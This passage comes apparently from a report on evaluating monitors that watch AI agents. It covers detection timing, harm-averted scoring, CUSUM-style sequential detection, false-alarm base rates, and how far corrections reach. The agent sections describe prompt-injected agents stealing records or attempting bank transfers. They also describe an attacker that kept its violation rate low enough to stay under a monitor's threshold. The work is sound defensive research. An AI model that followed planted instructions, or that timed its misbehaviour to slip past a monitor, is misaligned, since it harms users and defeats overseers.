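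Many accuracy figures come from finished runs. The best model in *HINTBench* (2026) scored 80 out of 100 on complete runs, using a measure that combines precision and recall. On runs cut off just after the first risky action, the best score was 64, and the models tended to call unsafe runs safe. The two sets of runs differed, so the drop doesn't exactly measure the effect of the missing steps. *CatchBench* (2026) scores live detection and after-the-fact audits separately, and its live measures include time to detection.

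### How early is too early?

Almost all the badly timed flags in the study by Pramod and colleagues were early, which isn't obviously a fault, since an operator would usually be glad of a warning during the preparations for a real attack. They read 21 of the early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps. Only one was raised when the transcript so far contained nothing harmful. When they also counted flags up to four messages before the window as timely, the share of timely flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points in the monitors they checked.

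The labels are also uncertain. Language models labelled the start of the window in the decomposition attacks, and when two different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. With a strict boundary, a difference of one message can turn a success into a failure.

The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (2026) is designed to raise the alarm early, while the risk is still mild. It uses a statistical model of how runs drift from safe states to unsafe ones. It caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language-model judge caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. The sample seems to have been small, since these percentages fit 38 violations and 34 safe runs.

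Whether a flag counts as a success can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned email at step 3, starts collecting customer records without permission at step 6, and sends them to an outsider at step 12. The monitor checks each step before it runs, so the theft can still be prevented when it checks step 12.

| First flag | Felicia and colleagues | Pramod and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
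|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | not timely | not timely | timely |
| Step 8 | timely | timely | timely |
| Step 11 | not timely | timely | timely |
| Step 13 | not timely | not timely | not timely |

The rule used by Gu and colleagues is closest to what an operator needs, because it depends on whether the harm was still preventable when the monitor stepped in. But a monitor can score well under this rule by stopping nearly everything. Two of the monitors they tested let through only 5% and 8% of unsafe runs but also stopped 65% and 59% of safe runs, respectively. Their own larger monitor let through 22% of unsafe runs and stopped 25% of safe ones. In a subset of 1,260 unsafe runs, it stepped in before the last step at which the harm was preventable 60% of the time, exactly at that step 29% of the time, and too late or not at all 11% of the time.

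An evaluator can tell a real warning from a lucky false alarm by reading the reason the monitor gave. In the example, a flag at step 5 deserves credit if the reason is the instructions in the email, but not if it is a harmless command. Checking reasons takes more work than comparing step numbers, but it fits the definition of detection delay, which ends with the first alarm about the harm. A monitor can also still get credit for a correct alarm after a false one, which it can't when only the first flag counts.

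### Steps, minutes and room to act

StepShield uses the same three-step window for every kind of harm, although even one step is too long when an agent deletes a database, and ten may be fine for a slow leak. Three steps is also generous in a benchmark whose runs average about 13 steps. If the harm begins in the last four steps of a run, any flag after the onset counts as early. On the larger set of runs, the judge's early intervention rate was 0.34 with a window of one step, 0.59 with three and 0.91 with ten. The judge scored highest of the monitors at every window, so the choice of window affects the headline figure more than the ranking.

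A step is also a poor unit of time. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a language-model monitor that needed about 33 seconds to check one action, while the agents took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn. Suppose this monitor reviews the fastest agent's actions one by one after they have run. The agent completes a harmful tenth step after 58 seconds, and the monitor finishes checking that step about five and a half minutes into the run. By then the agent has taken almost 50 further steps, but a benchmark that counts steps would record an intervention gap of zero.

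Running several checks in parallel would clear the backlog, but each alarm would still come 33 seconds after the action. If the agent had to wait for every check, it would work nearly seven times more slowly.

Some monitors fail because their alarms depend on how much time passes between an agent's actions. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studied a monitor that adds up signs of trouble, such as errors, and lets the total fade with a half-life of 150 seconds. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs and changed only the time between actions. With gaps of a second or less, the total crossed the alarm threshold in every run and stayed above it, so the alarm was almost constant. With gaps of a minute, it crossed the threshold in one run, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more, it never did.

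A monitor that subtracted a fixed amount at each step, whatever the time between steps, raised the same alarms at every speed, but it raised 26 in a typical run, too many to be useful. Modgil also measured the real gaps between steps in five runs of a small model and found a median of 1.5 seconds. In a later correction, he notes that agents built on larger models work more slowly, and that in short sessions the total never got high enough to stay above the threshold. A replay test should therefore keep the agent's real timing.

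How long a failure lasts also affects the score. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* used 2,823 runs to compare monitors at fixed false-alarm rates. A monitor that accumulated evidence over several steps detected more failures than one that judged each step separately. Its lead was 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the step where the failure began, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more.

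In runs from another research group, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset, and neither monitor caught any of these. The accumulating monitor caught 51% of the failures that lasted at least nine more steps, but only 5% of all failures, because only 7% lasted that long. The same monitor would have scored much higher on a benchmark full of long failures. Evaluators should report how long harmful runs continue after the onset, and test on failures as short as those the operator expects.

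### Scoring by the harm averted

A better score would measure how much a monitor reduces harm. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* did this for simulated anthrax attacks. It assumed that doctors would recognise an attack by the tenth day even without a surveillance system. It scored each earlier detection by the share of lives it would save compared with detection on day nine, and gave a missed attack a score of zero. The study repeated the calculation for years of healthy life and for costs.

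StepShield offers a partial measure, the share of the text in the harmful part of a run that a flag prevents from taking effect. The judge scores 91% and the pattern matcher 79%, but these scores leave out missed runs and premature flags. Counting those as zero lowers the judge to about 81% and the pattern matcher to at most 17%. The measure also treats every word as equally harmful, so a deleted database could count for less than a long log message.

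For agents, the score can be the share of avoidable harm averted:

score = (harm without the monitor − harm with the monitor) / (harm without the monitor − unavoidable harm)

Each quantity is a total over all the harmful test runs, and a run the monitor misses counts at its full harm. The unavoidable harm is what would occur even if containment were immediate. The total includes harm up to containment, and the time people take to decide and act should be the same for every monitor in a comparison. OpenAI's alert of 19 July scores zero for the harm to Hugging Face because the intrusion was already over.

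In this invented example, two monitors review actions after they run. Monitor A is fast but misses a fifth of harmful runs, and monitor B is slow but misses few. Containment takes 30 minutes after an alarm. Without an alarm, the harm ends after four hours, when a scheduled reset stops all the agents. The leak exposes 1,000 records an hour, and the spreading harm starts with one case and doubles every 30 minutes.

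| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Time to alarm | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Time to containment | 40 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Leak: records lost in a caught run | 667 | 2,500 |
| Leak: records lost in a missed run | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **Leak: avoidable harm averted** | **67%** | **36%** |
| Spread: cases in a caught run | 2.5 | 32 |
| Spread: cases in a missed run | 256 | 256 |
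| **Spread: avoidable harm averted** | **80%** | **83%** |

Monitor A catches the leak in 80% of runs and saves 3,333 of the 4,000 records in each of those runs, so its score for the leak is 80% × 3,333/4,000, or about 67%. One case of the spreading harm is unavoidable, which leaves 255 avoidable cases per run. Monitor B averts 224 of them in 95% of runs, so its score for the spreading harm is 83%.

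Monitor A is much better against the leak, but monitor B is slightly better against the spreading harm because half of all the cases appear in the last 30 minutes before the reset. Even a late alarm prevents most of them, while a run the monitor misses produces all 256.

The result depends on when the harm would have ended by itself. If the reset came after three hours, monitor A would avert 78% of the avoidable cases and monitor B 48%. An evaluator therefore has to state that time and justify it, for example by citing the longest session the system allows.

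An average can also hide whether harm stayed within acceptable limits. With a harm budget of 10 cases, monitor A keeps 80 of the 100 runs within it and monitor B keeps none, even though B has the higher score. An operator who can tolerate some large outbreaks may reasonably prefer B. If any outbreak above 10 cases would be a disaster, A is the better choice, although its 20 missed runs would still be unacceptable without a second safeguard.

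The score leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that stopped every agent at its first step would get 100%. The anthrax study dealt with this by plotting the share of lives saved against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The same graph for an agent monitor would show how much more harm the monitor prevents for each increase in false alarms.

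## Paying for speed in false alarms

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between fast alarms and false alarms since the 1920s, when factories wanted to notice quickly that a machine had drifted out of adjustment. Using methods from their field, sequential detection, an operator can calculate how much delay they must accept to have fewer false alarms.

### Adding up the evidence

The earliest scheme, Shewhart's, raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. It used only the latest measurement, so it could be very slow to detect a small change (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a rule called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

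The evidence from one step is the natural logarithm of a ratio: how likely the observation is if harm has begun, divided by how likely it is if nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor marks each step of an agent's run as suspicious or clean. In normal work it marks 10% of steps as suspicious, and once harm has begun it marks 50%. A suspicious step then adds ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61 units of evidence. A clean step subtracts 0.59, because ln(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.59. The rule is:

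new total = old total + evidence from this step, or 0 if that is negative

The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. Here are five steps with a threshold of 4:

| Step | Mark | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | suspicious | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | clean | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 4 | suspicious | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 5 | suspicious | +1.61 | 4.24 (alarm) |

Without the floor at zero, the total at step 5 would be only 3.65, and after a thousand clean steps an agent could misbehave for a long time before the total recovered. A monitor that raised an alarm at every suspicious step would have reacted at step 2, but it would raise a false alarm every ten steps in normal work.

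The accumulating monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* was a CUSUM, and it did much better on long failures than on short ones.

### The delay that fewer false alarms cost

The average run length is the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing is wrong. For a CUSUM, it is at least e raised to the threshold, so a threshold of 4 guarantees an average of at least about 55 steps, and a threshold of 9.2 guarantees at least about 10,000.

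Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how short the delay can be for a given average run length. He took the worst case over when the change happens and what the monitor has seen before it. For long run lengths, the result is approximately:

shortest worst-case delay = ln(average run length) / evidence gained per step

Lorden showed that Page's rule approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that no rule with the same average run length as Page's has a shorter worst-case delay.

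The evidence gained per step is an average over the steps after the harm begins. In the example it is half of 1.61 minus half of 0.59, or about 0.5 units. The delay is then about 18 steps at a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 steps, and about 28 steps at one in a million.

At a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 steps, 20,000 agents that take 50 steps each would produce about 100 false alarms. An operator of such a fleet might well want a rate of one in a million. The nine extra steps increase the damage by about half if the harm grows steadily, nearly double it if the harm doubles every ten steps, and multiply it by about eight if the harm doubles every three. How many false alarms an operator should tolerate therefore depends on how fast the harm spreads.

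Better evidence helps more than a different threshold. If each step provides 1 unit of evidence instead of 0.5, the delay for one false alarm in a million falls from 28 steps to 14, which is shorter than the original delay for one in 10,000. A monitor can get more evidence by watching several agents. If ten agents go wrong together and each produces only 0.05 units per step, a monitor watching one agent needs about 184 steps, while a monitor that adds up the evidence from all ten needs about 18. This assumes that the monitor knows which ten to add up and that their signals are independent. Halme and Koivunen review methods for cases where the affected group is unknown, and these methods need more time.

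In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, all four detection rules were slowest when the change came at the start, before any evidence had accumulated. The CUSUM had the shortest delay in that worst case, but the other three were faster than the CUSUM when the change came later.

A fixed threshold will also eventually raise a false alarm on any agent that runs indefinitely. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, instead limit the chance of any false alarm during a whole run. Their thresholds rise with the logarithm of time, and the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

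### When the harm compounds

An average delay can badly understate the damage from a harm that doubles. Suppose two incidents each start with one case and double every three steps, and the alarms come after 6 and 30 steps. The average delay is 18 steps, enough time for one case to become 64. But the incidents actually reach 4 and 1,024 cases before their alarms, an average of 514.

In *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, Poor (1998) looked for the best detection rule when the penalty for delay grows exponentially. He found that the ordinary CUSUM can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with that rule. According to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016), this happens when the penalty grows too fast relative to the evidence.

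Poor's rule slightly modifies Page's by adding a constant at each step, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the harm grows per step. For a harm that doubles every three steps, that factor is 1.26 and the constant is 0.23. In the example, a suspicious step now adds 1.84 and a clean one subtracts only 0.36, so clean steps do less to offset earlier suspicious ones.

Because totals now rise more easily, keeping to one false alarm in 10,000 steps requires a threshold of about 19 instead of 9.2. The average delay rises from 18 steps to about 26, but very late alarms become rarer. Under the ordinary CUSUM, the chance that a harm is still undetected eventually falls by less than 15% per step, while the harm grows by 26% per step, so the average damage has no upper limit. Under Poor's rule, that chance falls by at least 22% per step, which is just enough to keep the average finite. A real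 harm can only spread to a limited number of agents, so the average is never infinite in practice, but the latest alarms can still account for most of the damage.

That comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. An operator can also assign a penalty to false alarms and let their number vary. For penalties that grow steadily with delay, *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that a higher penalty per unit of delay lowers the best threshold. With the lower threshold, the alarm comes no later in any run, but there are more false alarms.

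For exponential costs, Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, solved a continuous-time version of Poor's problem. The rule considers every moment at which the harm might have started and gives more weight to earlier ones, because the harm would have had longer to grow. If harms rarely start and a short delay costs much less than a false alarm, Beibel's formula for the best threshold reduces to a simple form:

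best threshold = (evidence rate − growth rate of the harm) / initial cost of delay

The growth rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, and harm is measured relative to that of a false alarm. At 0.5 units of evidence per step, the best threshold for harm that doubles every ten steps is 86% of the threshold for harm that doesn't compound. It falls to 54% when harm doubles every three steps and 31% when it doubles every two. At a doubling time of about 1.4 steps, the threshold reaches zero, because the harm grows as fast as the evidence and waiting for more evidence is no longer worthwhile. At that rate, an operator has to slow the spread or check actions before they run.

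### The bound against a real detector

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, June 2026) applied the delay bound to hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's answer. The test used 2,700 answers in which people had marked any hallucinations, and 943 contained at least one. Each detector used 33 signals for every token (a word or part of a word) and was meant to raise an alarm soon after the first hallucination began.

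By Itkin's estimate, the signals carry about 3.5 units of evidence per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is ln(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Three of the detectors did much worse:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, judges each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, judges each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
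| Neural network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delays were 56 to 66 tokens.

Most of the gap between 11.5 tokens and 1.3 comes from evidence that the detector never uses. The neural network reduces 33 signals to one score, which carries only 0.78 units per token. Putting 0.78 into the formula gives 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because successive scores overlap heavily, while the formula assumes that each adds new evidence. Neither adding more signals nor recalibrating the score helped. An operator who applies the bound to an agent monitor should therefore measure the evidence in the monitor's score, because a calculation based on everything in the logs would give far too short a delay.

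One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a high rate to allow. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms occurred at random, about 70% of answers without a hallucination would contain at least one. Cutting that share to 1% would roughly double the delay given by the formula.

The bound also assumes that the monitor's model of harmful behavior is accurate. In the earlier example, the monitor is designed to detect an agent that takes suspicious steps 50% of the time. Suppose a more careful harmful agent takes them only 25% of the time, which is still two and a half times the normal rate. The evidence averages −0.04 per step, so the total tends to fall, and the alarm sounds only after a chance run of suspicious steps. The delay therefore grows exponentially with the threshold instead of in proportion to it. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on how agents reuse past reasoning,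 analyses this situation for detectors that add up scores.

### A replay of attacked agents

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) replayed recorded runs of a banking agent from an earlier experiment in the same study to see when a monitor would have stopped them. In 48 streams of four tasks each, an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read, trying to make it transfer money or change a password. Another 48 streams had no attack.

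The monitor added up evidence after every task, using assumed violation rates of 5% of tasks normally and 50% under attack. It stopped the agent permanently once the evidence for an attack reached odds of 20 to 1. It stopped 31 of the 48 attacked streams, after an average of 2.68 tasks, and failed to stop the other 17 within the four tasks. It raised no false alarms in the 48 clean streams. Without a monitor, the attacked streams averaged 2.00 violations, and the monitor prevented only 0.44 of these.

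Singh concludes that statistical monitoring alone isn't enough over short horizons, and that operators also need limits on agents' access and verified checks while the agents run.

The conclusion is right for this monitor, but the result follows almost entirely from the monitor's settings. One violation adds 2.3 units of evidence and the threshold is 3.0, so the monitor can never stop an agent before its second violation. In a stream of four tasks, any two violations are enough to cross the threshold. The 17 missed streams were therefore those with at most one violation, and four of them had none. A monitor that read the agent's individual actions could gather evidence within a task, perhaps before any money moved. The replay doesn't show how well such a monitor would do.

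The clean streams are also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. None contained a violation, so this monitor had nothing to react to, and a true rate of about 6% could still produce 0 false alarms out of 48.

More time helps, if the harm is one that the operator can survive several times. In a live test, Singh gave the agent 24 tasks and used a language model as the attacker. The attacker knew the monitor's exact rule and could see its running total. This allowed it to attack just rarely enough to avoid an alarm: a monitor tuned to a 50% violation rate tends to lose evidence when the actual rate is below about 22%. Singh therefore also tested a monitor that considers many possible rates at once. The results per run were:

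| | No monitor | Tuned to one rate | Many rates at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 0 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Violations | 12.00 | 4.71 | 3.81 |
| Tasks carried out | 24.0 | 16.7 | 12.2 |

The better monitor prevented 68% of violations, compared with 22% in the four-task replay. Much of the reduction came because half as much work got done, although the attacker also held back to avoid being caught. Nearly four violations per run would still be far too many if each were an irreversible bank transfer, which supports Singh's case for checking actions before they happen.

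### How many alarms are right

The average run length describes what happens when nothing is wrong. The person who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, which depends on the base rate, the share of runs that are harmful:

share of alarms that are right = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For the language-model judge tested by Felicia and colleagues, with its recall of 95.4% and false-positive rate of 5.6%, the formula gives these results per 10,000 runs:

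| Harmful runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 773 | 515 | 60% |
| 1% | 95 | 554 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 559 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 560 | 0.2% |

A reviewer has good reason to take each alarm seriously when the base rate is 8.1%. At 0.1%, the reviewer would dismiss about 59 false alarms for every real one and might reasonably start to expect the next alarm to be false.

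False alarms also slow the operator's response. If each of the 569 alarms in the third row takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 95 hours. An operator with 10,000 runs a day would need twelve full-time reviewers. With only six, the backlog and the decision delay would grow every day. For a harm that doubles every 30 minutes, one hour in the queue quadruples the damage. Checking can be slow even with automated help. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites research in which automated methods identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, but the responsible step only 14.2% of the time.

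Automatic stopping removes the queue, but the monitor then stops 5.6% of all harmless runs. At a base rate of 0.1%, automatic stopping is worthwhile only if the harm averted by stopping a harmful run is at least 59 times the cost of stopping a harmless one. If a needless stop wastes $20 of work, each correct stop must avert more than about $1,170 of harm. That threshold is easy to meet for an agent with access to a production database, but hard to meet for one that drafts emails. A milder response than a full stop would lower the threshold. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several, including human review and suspending a single feature.

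To make half of the alarms correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the operator would have to cut false alarms by a factor of 59. For a monitor that gains 0.5 units of evidence per step, this would add about eight steps of delay, during which a harm that doubles every three steps grows more than sixfold.

A single false-positive rate can also hide large differences. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* (Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues, 2007) tested five standard outbreak-detection models on visits to a children's hospital. The false-alarm rate almost always varied with the day of the week, the month and the year, so the same alarm could be stronger evidence of an outbreak on some days than on others. An agent monitor could easily have the same problem if, say, port scans are routine in security tests but alarming in billing tasks. Operators should measure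 false alarms separately for each type of work.

The base rate can also change during an incident. Once one agent is found to be spreading a harmful plan, the agents that read its messages are much more likely than usual to be harmful. Suppose that contact raises their chance from 0.1% to 8.1%. The operator could then lower the threshold for those agents by about 4.5 units and still be as confident in each alarm as before. At 0.5 units per step, the alarm would come nine steps earlier, which is about the time saved by accepting one false alarm in 10,000 steps instead of one in a million. To do this, the operator needs to have a record of which agents have read what in place before the incident starts.

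## Measuring how much of the harm a correction reaches

A record of which agents have read what also helps after an incident, when the operator has to find everyone and everything the harm has affected. Containment keeps a harm from reaching new victims, but restoring a deleted file or telling people that a claim they believed was false takes a correction, such as a fact-check, a product recall or a clean-up of the affected systems. Correction reach is the share of the people and systems already affected that the correction reaches.

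A correction can prevent future exposure and repair harm already done. Deleting a false post prevents further views but does nothing for people who have already read it. A car recall is mostly repair, because the faulty cars are already on the road. Delay always weakens prevention, because less exposure is left to prevent, but it weakens repair only if those affected become harder to find or the harm becomes harder to reverse.

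### A formula for the remaining harm

If a correction stops all further exposure, the share of the harm that remains is:

remaining harm = exposure already past × (1 − reach × effectiveness)

Past exposure is measured as a share of all the exposure that would have occurred without the correction. Effectiveness is the share of the harm that the correction undoes in those it reaches. A correction that reaches half of those affected and undoes 60% of the harm in each repairs 30% of the past harm. If 80% of the exposure is past and the correction prevents the rest, the remaining harm is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56% of what it would have been without the correction.

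Online posts get most of their attention early. If the rate of new views halves in every half-life, then:

exposure already past = 1 − 2^(−delay / half-life)

A correction after 15 hours comes after 99.9% of the exposure when the half-life is 1.5 hours, but after only about 35% when it is 24 hours. The table keeps the reach at 50% and the effectiveness at 60%, then shows the gain from halving the delay or from reaching everyone affected:

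| Half-life | Exposure past after 15 hours | Remaining harm | With half the delay | With full reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 99.9% | 70% | 68% | 40% |
| 6.25 hours | 81% | 57% | 40% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 25% | 14% | 14% |

With a half-life of 1.5 hours, a correction that comes twice as fast is still far too late, so finding more of those affected helps much more. With a half-life of 24 hours, the two improvements help equally. An operator who can't act within the first few half-lives should therefore focus more on finding those affected than on speed.

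Many corrections reduce later exposure without stopping it. The remaining harm then also includes the later exposure expected without the correction, multiplied by the share that the correction fails to prevent.

### Fact-checks on X

The best measurements come from Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

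*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X attached a note to 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a combination of posts without an attached note, whose views, likes and reposts had matched that post's over time until the note appeared.

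Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison. Counted from the moment of posting, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 shows that about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared. The same division for faster and slower notes gives the third column here:

| Note attached after | Reduction in later reposts | Reposts still to come | Reduction in all reposts |
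|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

Late notes had fewer reposts left to prevent and prevented a smaller share of them. Slaughter and colleagues treat this only as an association, because posts that get early notes may differ in other ways. In the slowest group, views after the note grew 13.6% more than in the comparison, perhaps because the note drew attention to a stale post. A very late correction can therefore add exposure, although the new viewers also see the note.

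*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger effect on later sharing. The researchers collected data on 237,677 posts, matched those with a displayed note to similar posts without one, and compared how reposts changed. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0%. But half of the notes took more than 18.1 hours to appear, while posts with notes received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours on average.

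With a half-life of 6.25 hours, the formula implies that 87% of reposts happen before the median note appears. Preventing 62% of the remaining 13% would reduce the total by about 8%, which is not far from the 11.6% that Slaughter and colleagues measured. A note can greatly reduce later sharing and still have almost no effect on the total. This may explain why one research team reported both a 61% reduction in spread and no effect on engagement with misinformation, a result that *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) finds curious.

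Most of the delay between the onset of harm and its containment comes after someone has spotted the problem. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first reply disputing a misleading post typically appears within about six minutes, while the first Community Note takes a median of 9.7 hours. The note then has to wait for ratings. For about 30,000 notes on health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict.

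Most notes never appear. Of the 48,295 health notes in *Better with Experience* (2026), raters found only 10.1% helpful, and Chuai and colleagues found the same share for notes on all subjects. The shortage of ratings is also getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that volunteers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the half-year before, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings hardly changed. Using language models to write notes faster would do little to fix the shortage of ratings, as *Better with Experience* acknowledges.

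### Removing the content

Removing a post stops further exposure to that copy but doesn't inform earlier readers, so its correction reach is zero. Its benefit depends entirely on how early the post is removed.

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined what Facebook removed around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Posts received 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack, and these removals disrupted less than 1% of the engagement the researchers had predicted.

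Other removals take much longer. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated removal times from the reports that platforms must file under the EU's Digital Services Act. In 2024, the estimated average time from posting to removal of illegal content was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between being notified and acting. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone flags the content.

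They then simulated the effect of such delays on a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it reduced illegal content by 95 to 100%. When it took one day on average, the number of people who saw any illegal content fell by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal had almost no effect.

These averages may make slow removal look better than it is. The simulation removes posts at random moments, so an average removal time of one day means 22% of illegal posts disappear within six hours. A platform that removed every post after exactly 24 hours would have the same average but none of those early removals. The simulation also deletes a removed post from every feed at once, which assumes that nobody has saved or re-uploaded it.

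### Why late removal can still help

Late action can still help when posts have a short half-life, because one post can lead to others. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models this with a branching process. It estimates how many further posts each tweet directly prompts, which is the R of earlier sections, and how quickly, using data from two hashtags that often accompany disputed claims, #climatescam and #americafirst. In the model, moderators remove every harmful post 24 hours after it appears, including those prompted by other harmful posts.

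| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of direct follow-ups | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| R without removal | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Direct follow-ups still to come after 24 hours | 14% | 19% |
| R with removal | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Average total posts, without and with removal | 4.0 and 2.8 | 1.8 and 1.5 |
| Reduction in harm | 29% | 13% |

The third to fifth rows follow from Schneider and Rizoiu's published formulas and typical values. Removal prevents a smaller share of direct follow-ups for #climatescam but prevents more harm overall, because each prevented post would have led to more posts. Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that moderators should prioritize the most contagious content.

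The result also shows a weakness in the half-life formula. Twenty-four hours is about 190 half-lives for #climatescam, so under the formula no exposure would be left to prevent by then. Schneider and Rizoiu instead use a curve that falls steeply at first and then very slowly, which leaves 14%. An operator should therefore measure how much activity remains after a long delay, because it can't be calculated from the half-life alone.

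The practical importance of the long tail is uncertain. Schneider and Rizoiu calculated the effect of removal rather than observing it. On their curve, about 8% of direct follow-ups are still to come after a week, whereas the removals that Goldstein and colleagues studied disrupted less than 1% of engagement at about that age. The platforms and measures differ, but the comparison suggests that the model may overstate the benefit of very late action.

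### How many of those affected see the correction

The studies of notes and removals mainly measure prevention. Repair is harder to measure, because a false claim and its correction often appear in different places and no single platform can track who saw both. *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (Singh, Lima and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 18,000 Facebook users in June and July 2020 on 11 false claims about COVID-19. The survey asked whether people had seen each claim and whether they had ever seen an official source confirm or deny it.

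Respondents were nearly twice as likely to have seen the claims as the fact-checks, so about half of those who saw a claim may never have seen its correction. The most widespread claim, that existing drugs for malaria and HIV could treat COVID-19, had reached 84% of respondents. The estimate of one half is rough because the answers depend on memory and the question did not separate fact-checks that denied a claim from those that confirmed it.

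In the English testing accident of 2020, contact tracers reached just over half of the patients' contacts, which is similar to the figure for the media.

Corrections also work better for some people than others. Singh and colleagues found that seeing fact-checks was associated with greater willingness to be vaccinated, and that this association was nearly strong enough to offset the link between false claims and reluctance. The exception was people who found the false claims believable, the group it is most important to persuade.

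Average reach can overstate how much past harm a correction repairs. Suppose a harm affects 100 people, 50 of them three times as badly as the rest. The correction reaches 80% of those with mild harm but only 20% of those with severe harm, and undoes 60% of the harm in everyone it reaches. Average reach is 50%, and multiplying that by 60% predicts that the correction repairs 30% of the past harm. It actually repairs 21%. Weighting reach by the amount of harm each person suffered corrects the error, because weighted reach is 35%, and 60% of that is 21%.

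A correction also has to last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X had displayed later disappeared, so anyone who saw the posts after that saw them without the notes. Even a lasting note covers only one platform. *Community Notes Across Platforms* found posts on Bluesky, another social network, that repeated claims that already had notes on X.

### Correcting what agents have done

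Corrections can work much better on agents than on people. Logs may show exactly which agents read a harmful message, so a correction can reach nearly all of them. Resetting an agent's context removes the message completely, whereas a person who reads a fact-check may still half believe the claim. But an agent may have changed files, copied data or passed the message on before the reset, and the correction has to cover all of that too.

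| Correction | What it prevents | What it leaves unrepaired | How to measure reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking stolen credentials | further use of them | anything already done with them | revoked credentials / all exposed credentials |
| Undoing changes | further use of the altered system | effects outside the system | restored items / all altered items |
| Removing bad entries from shared memory | new agents reading them | agents that have already read them | readers reset / all readers |
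| Telling third parties | harm they can still avert | harm they have already suffered | parties that acted / all affected parties |

In each case, the denominator is harder to measure than the numerator. Responders know how many credentials they revoked, for example, but have to reconstruct how many the agents saw.

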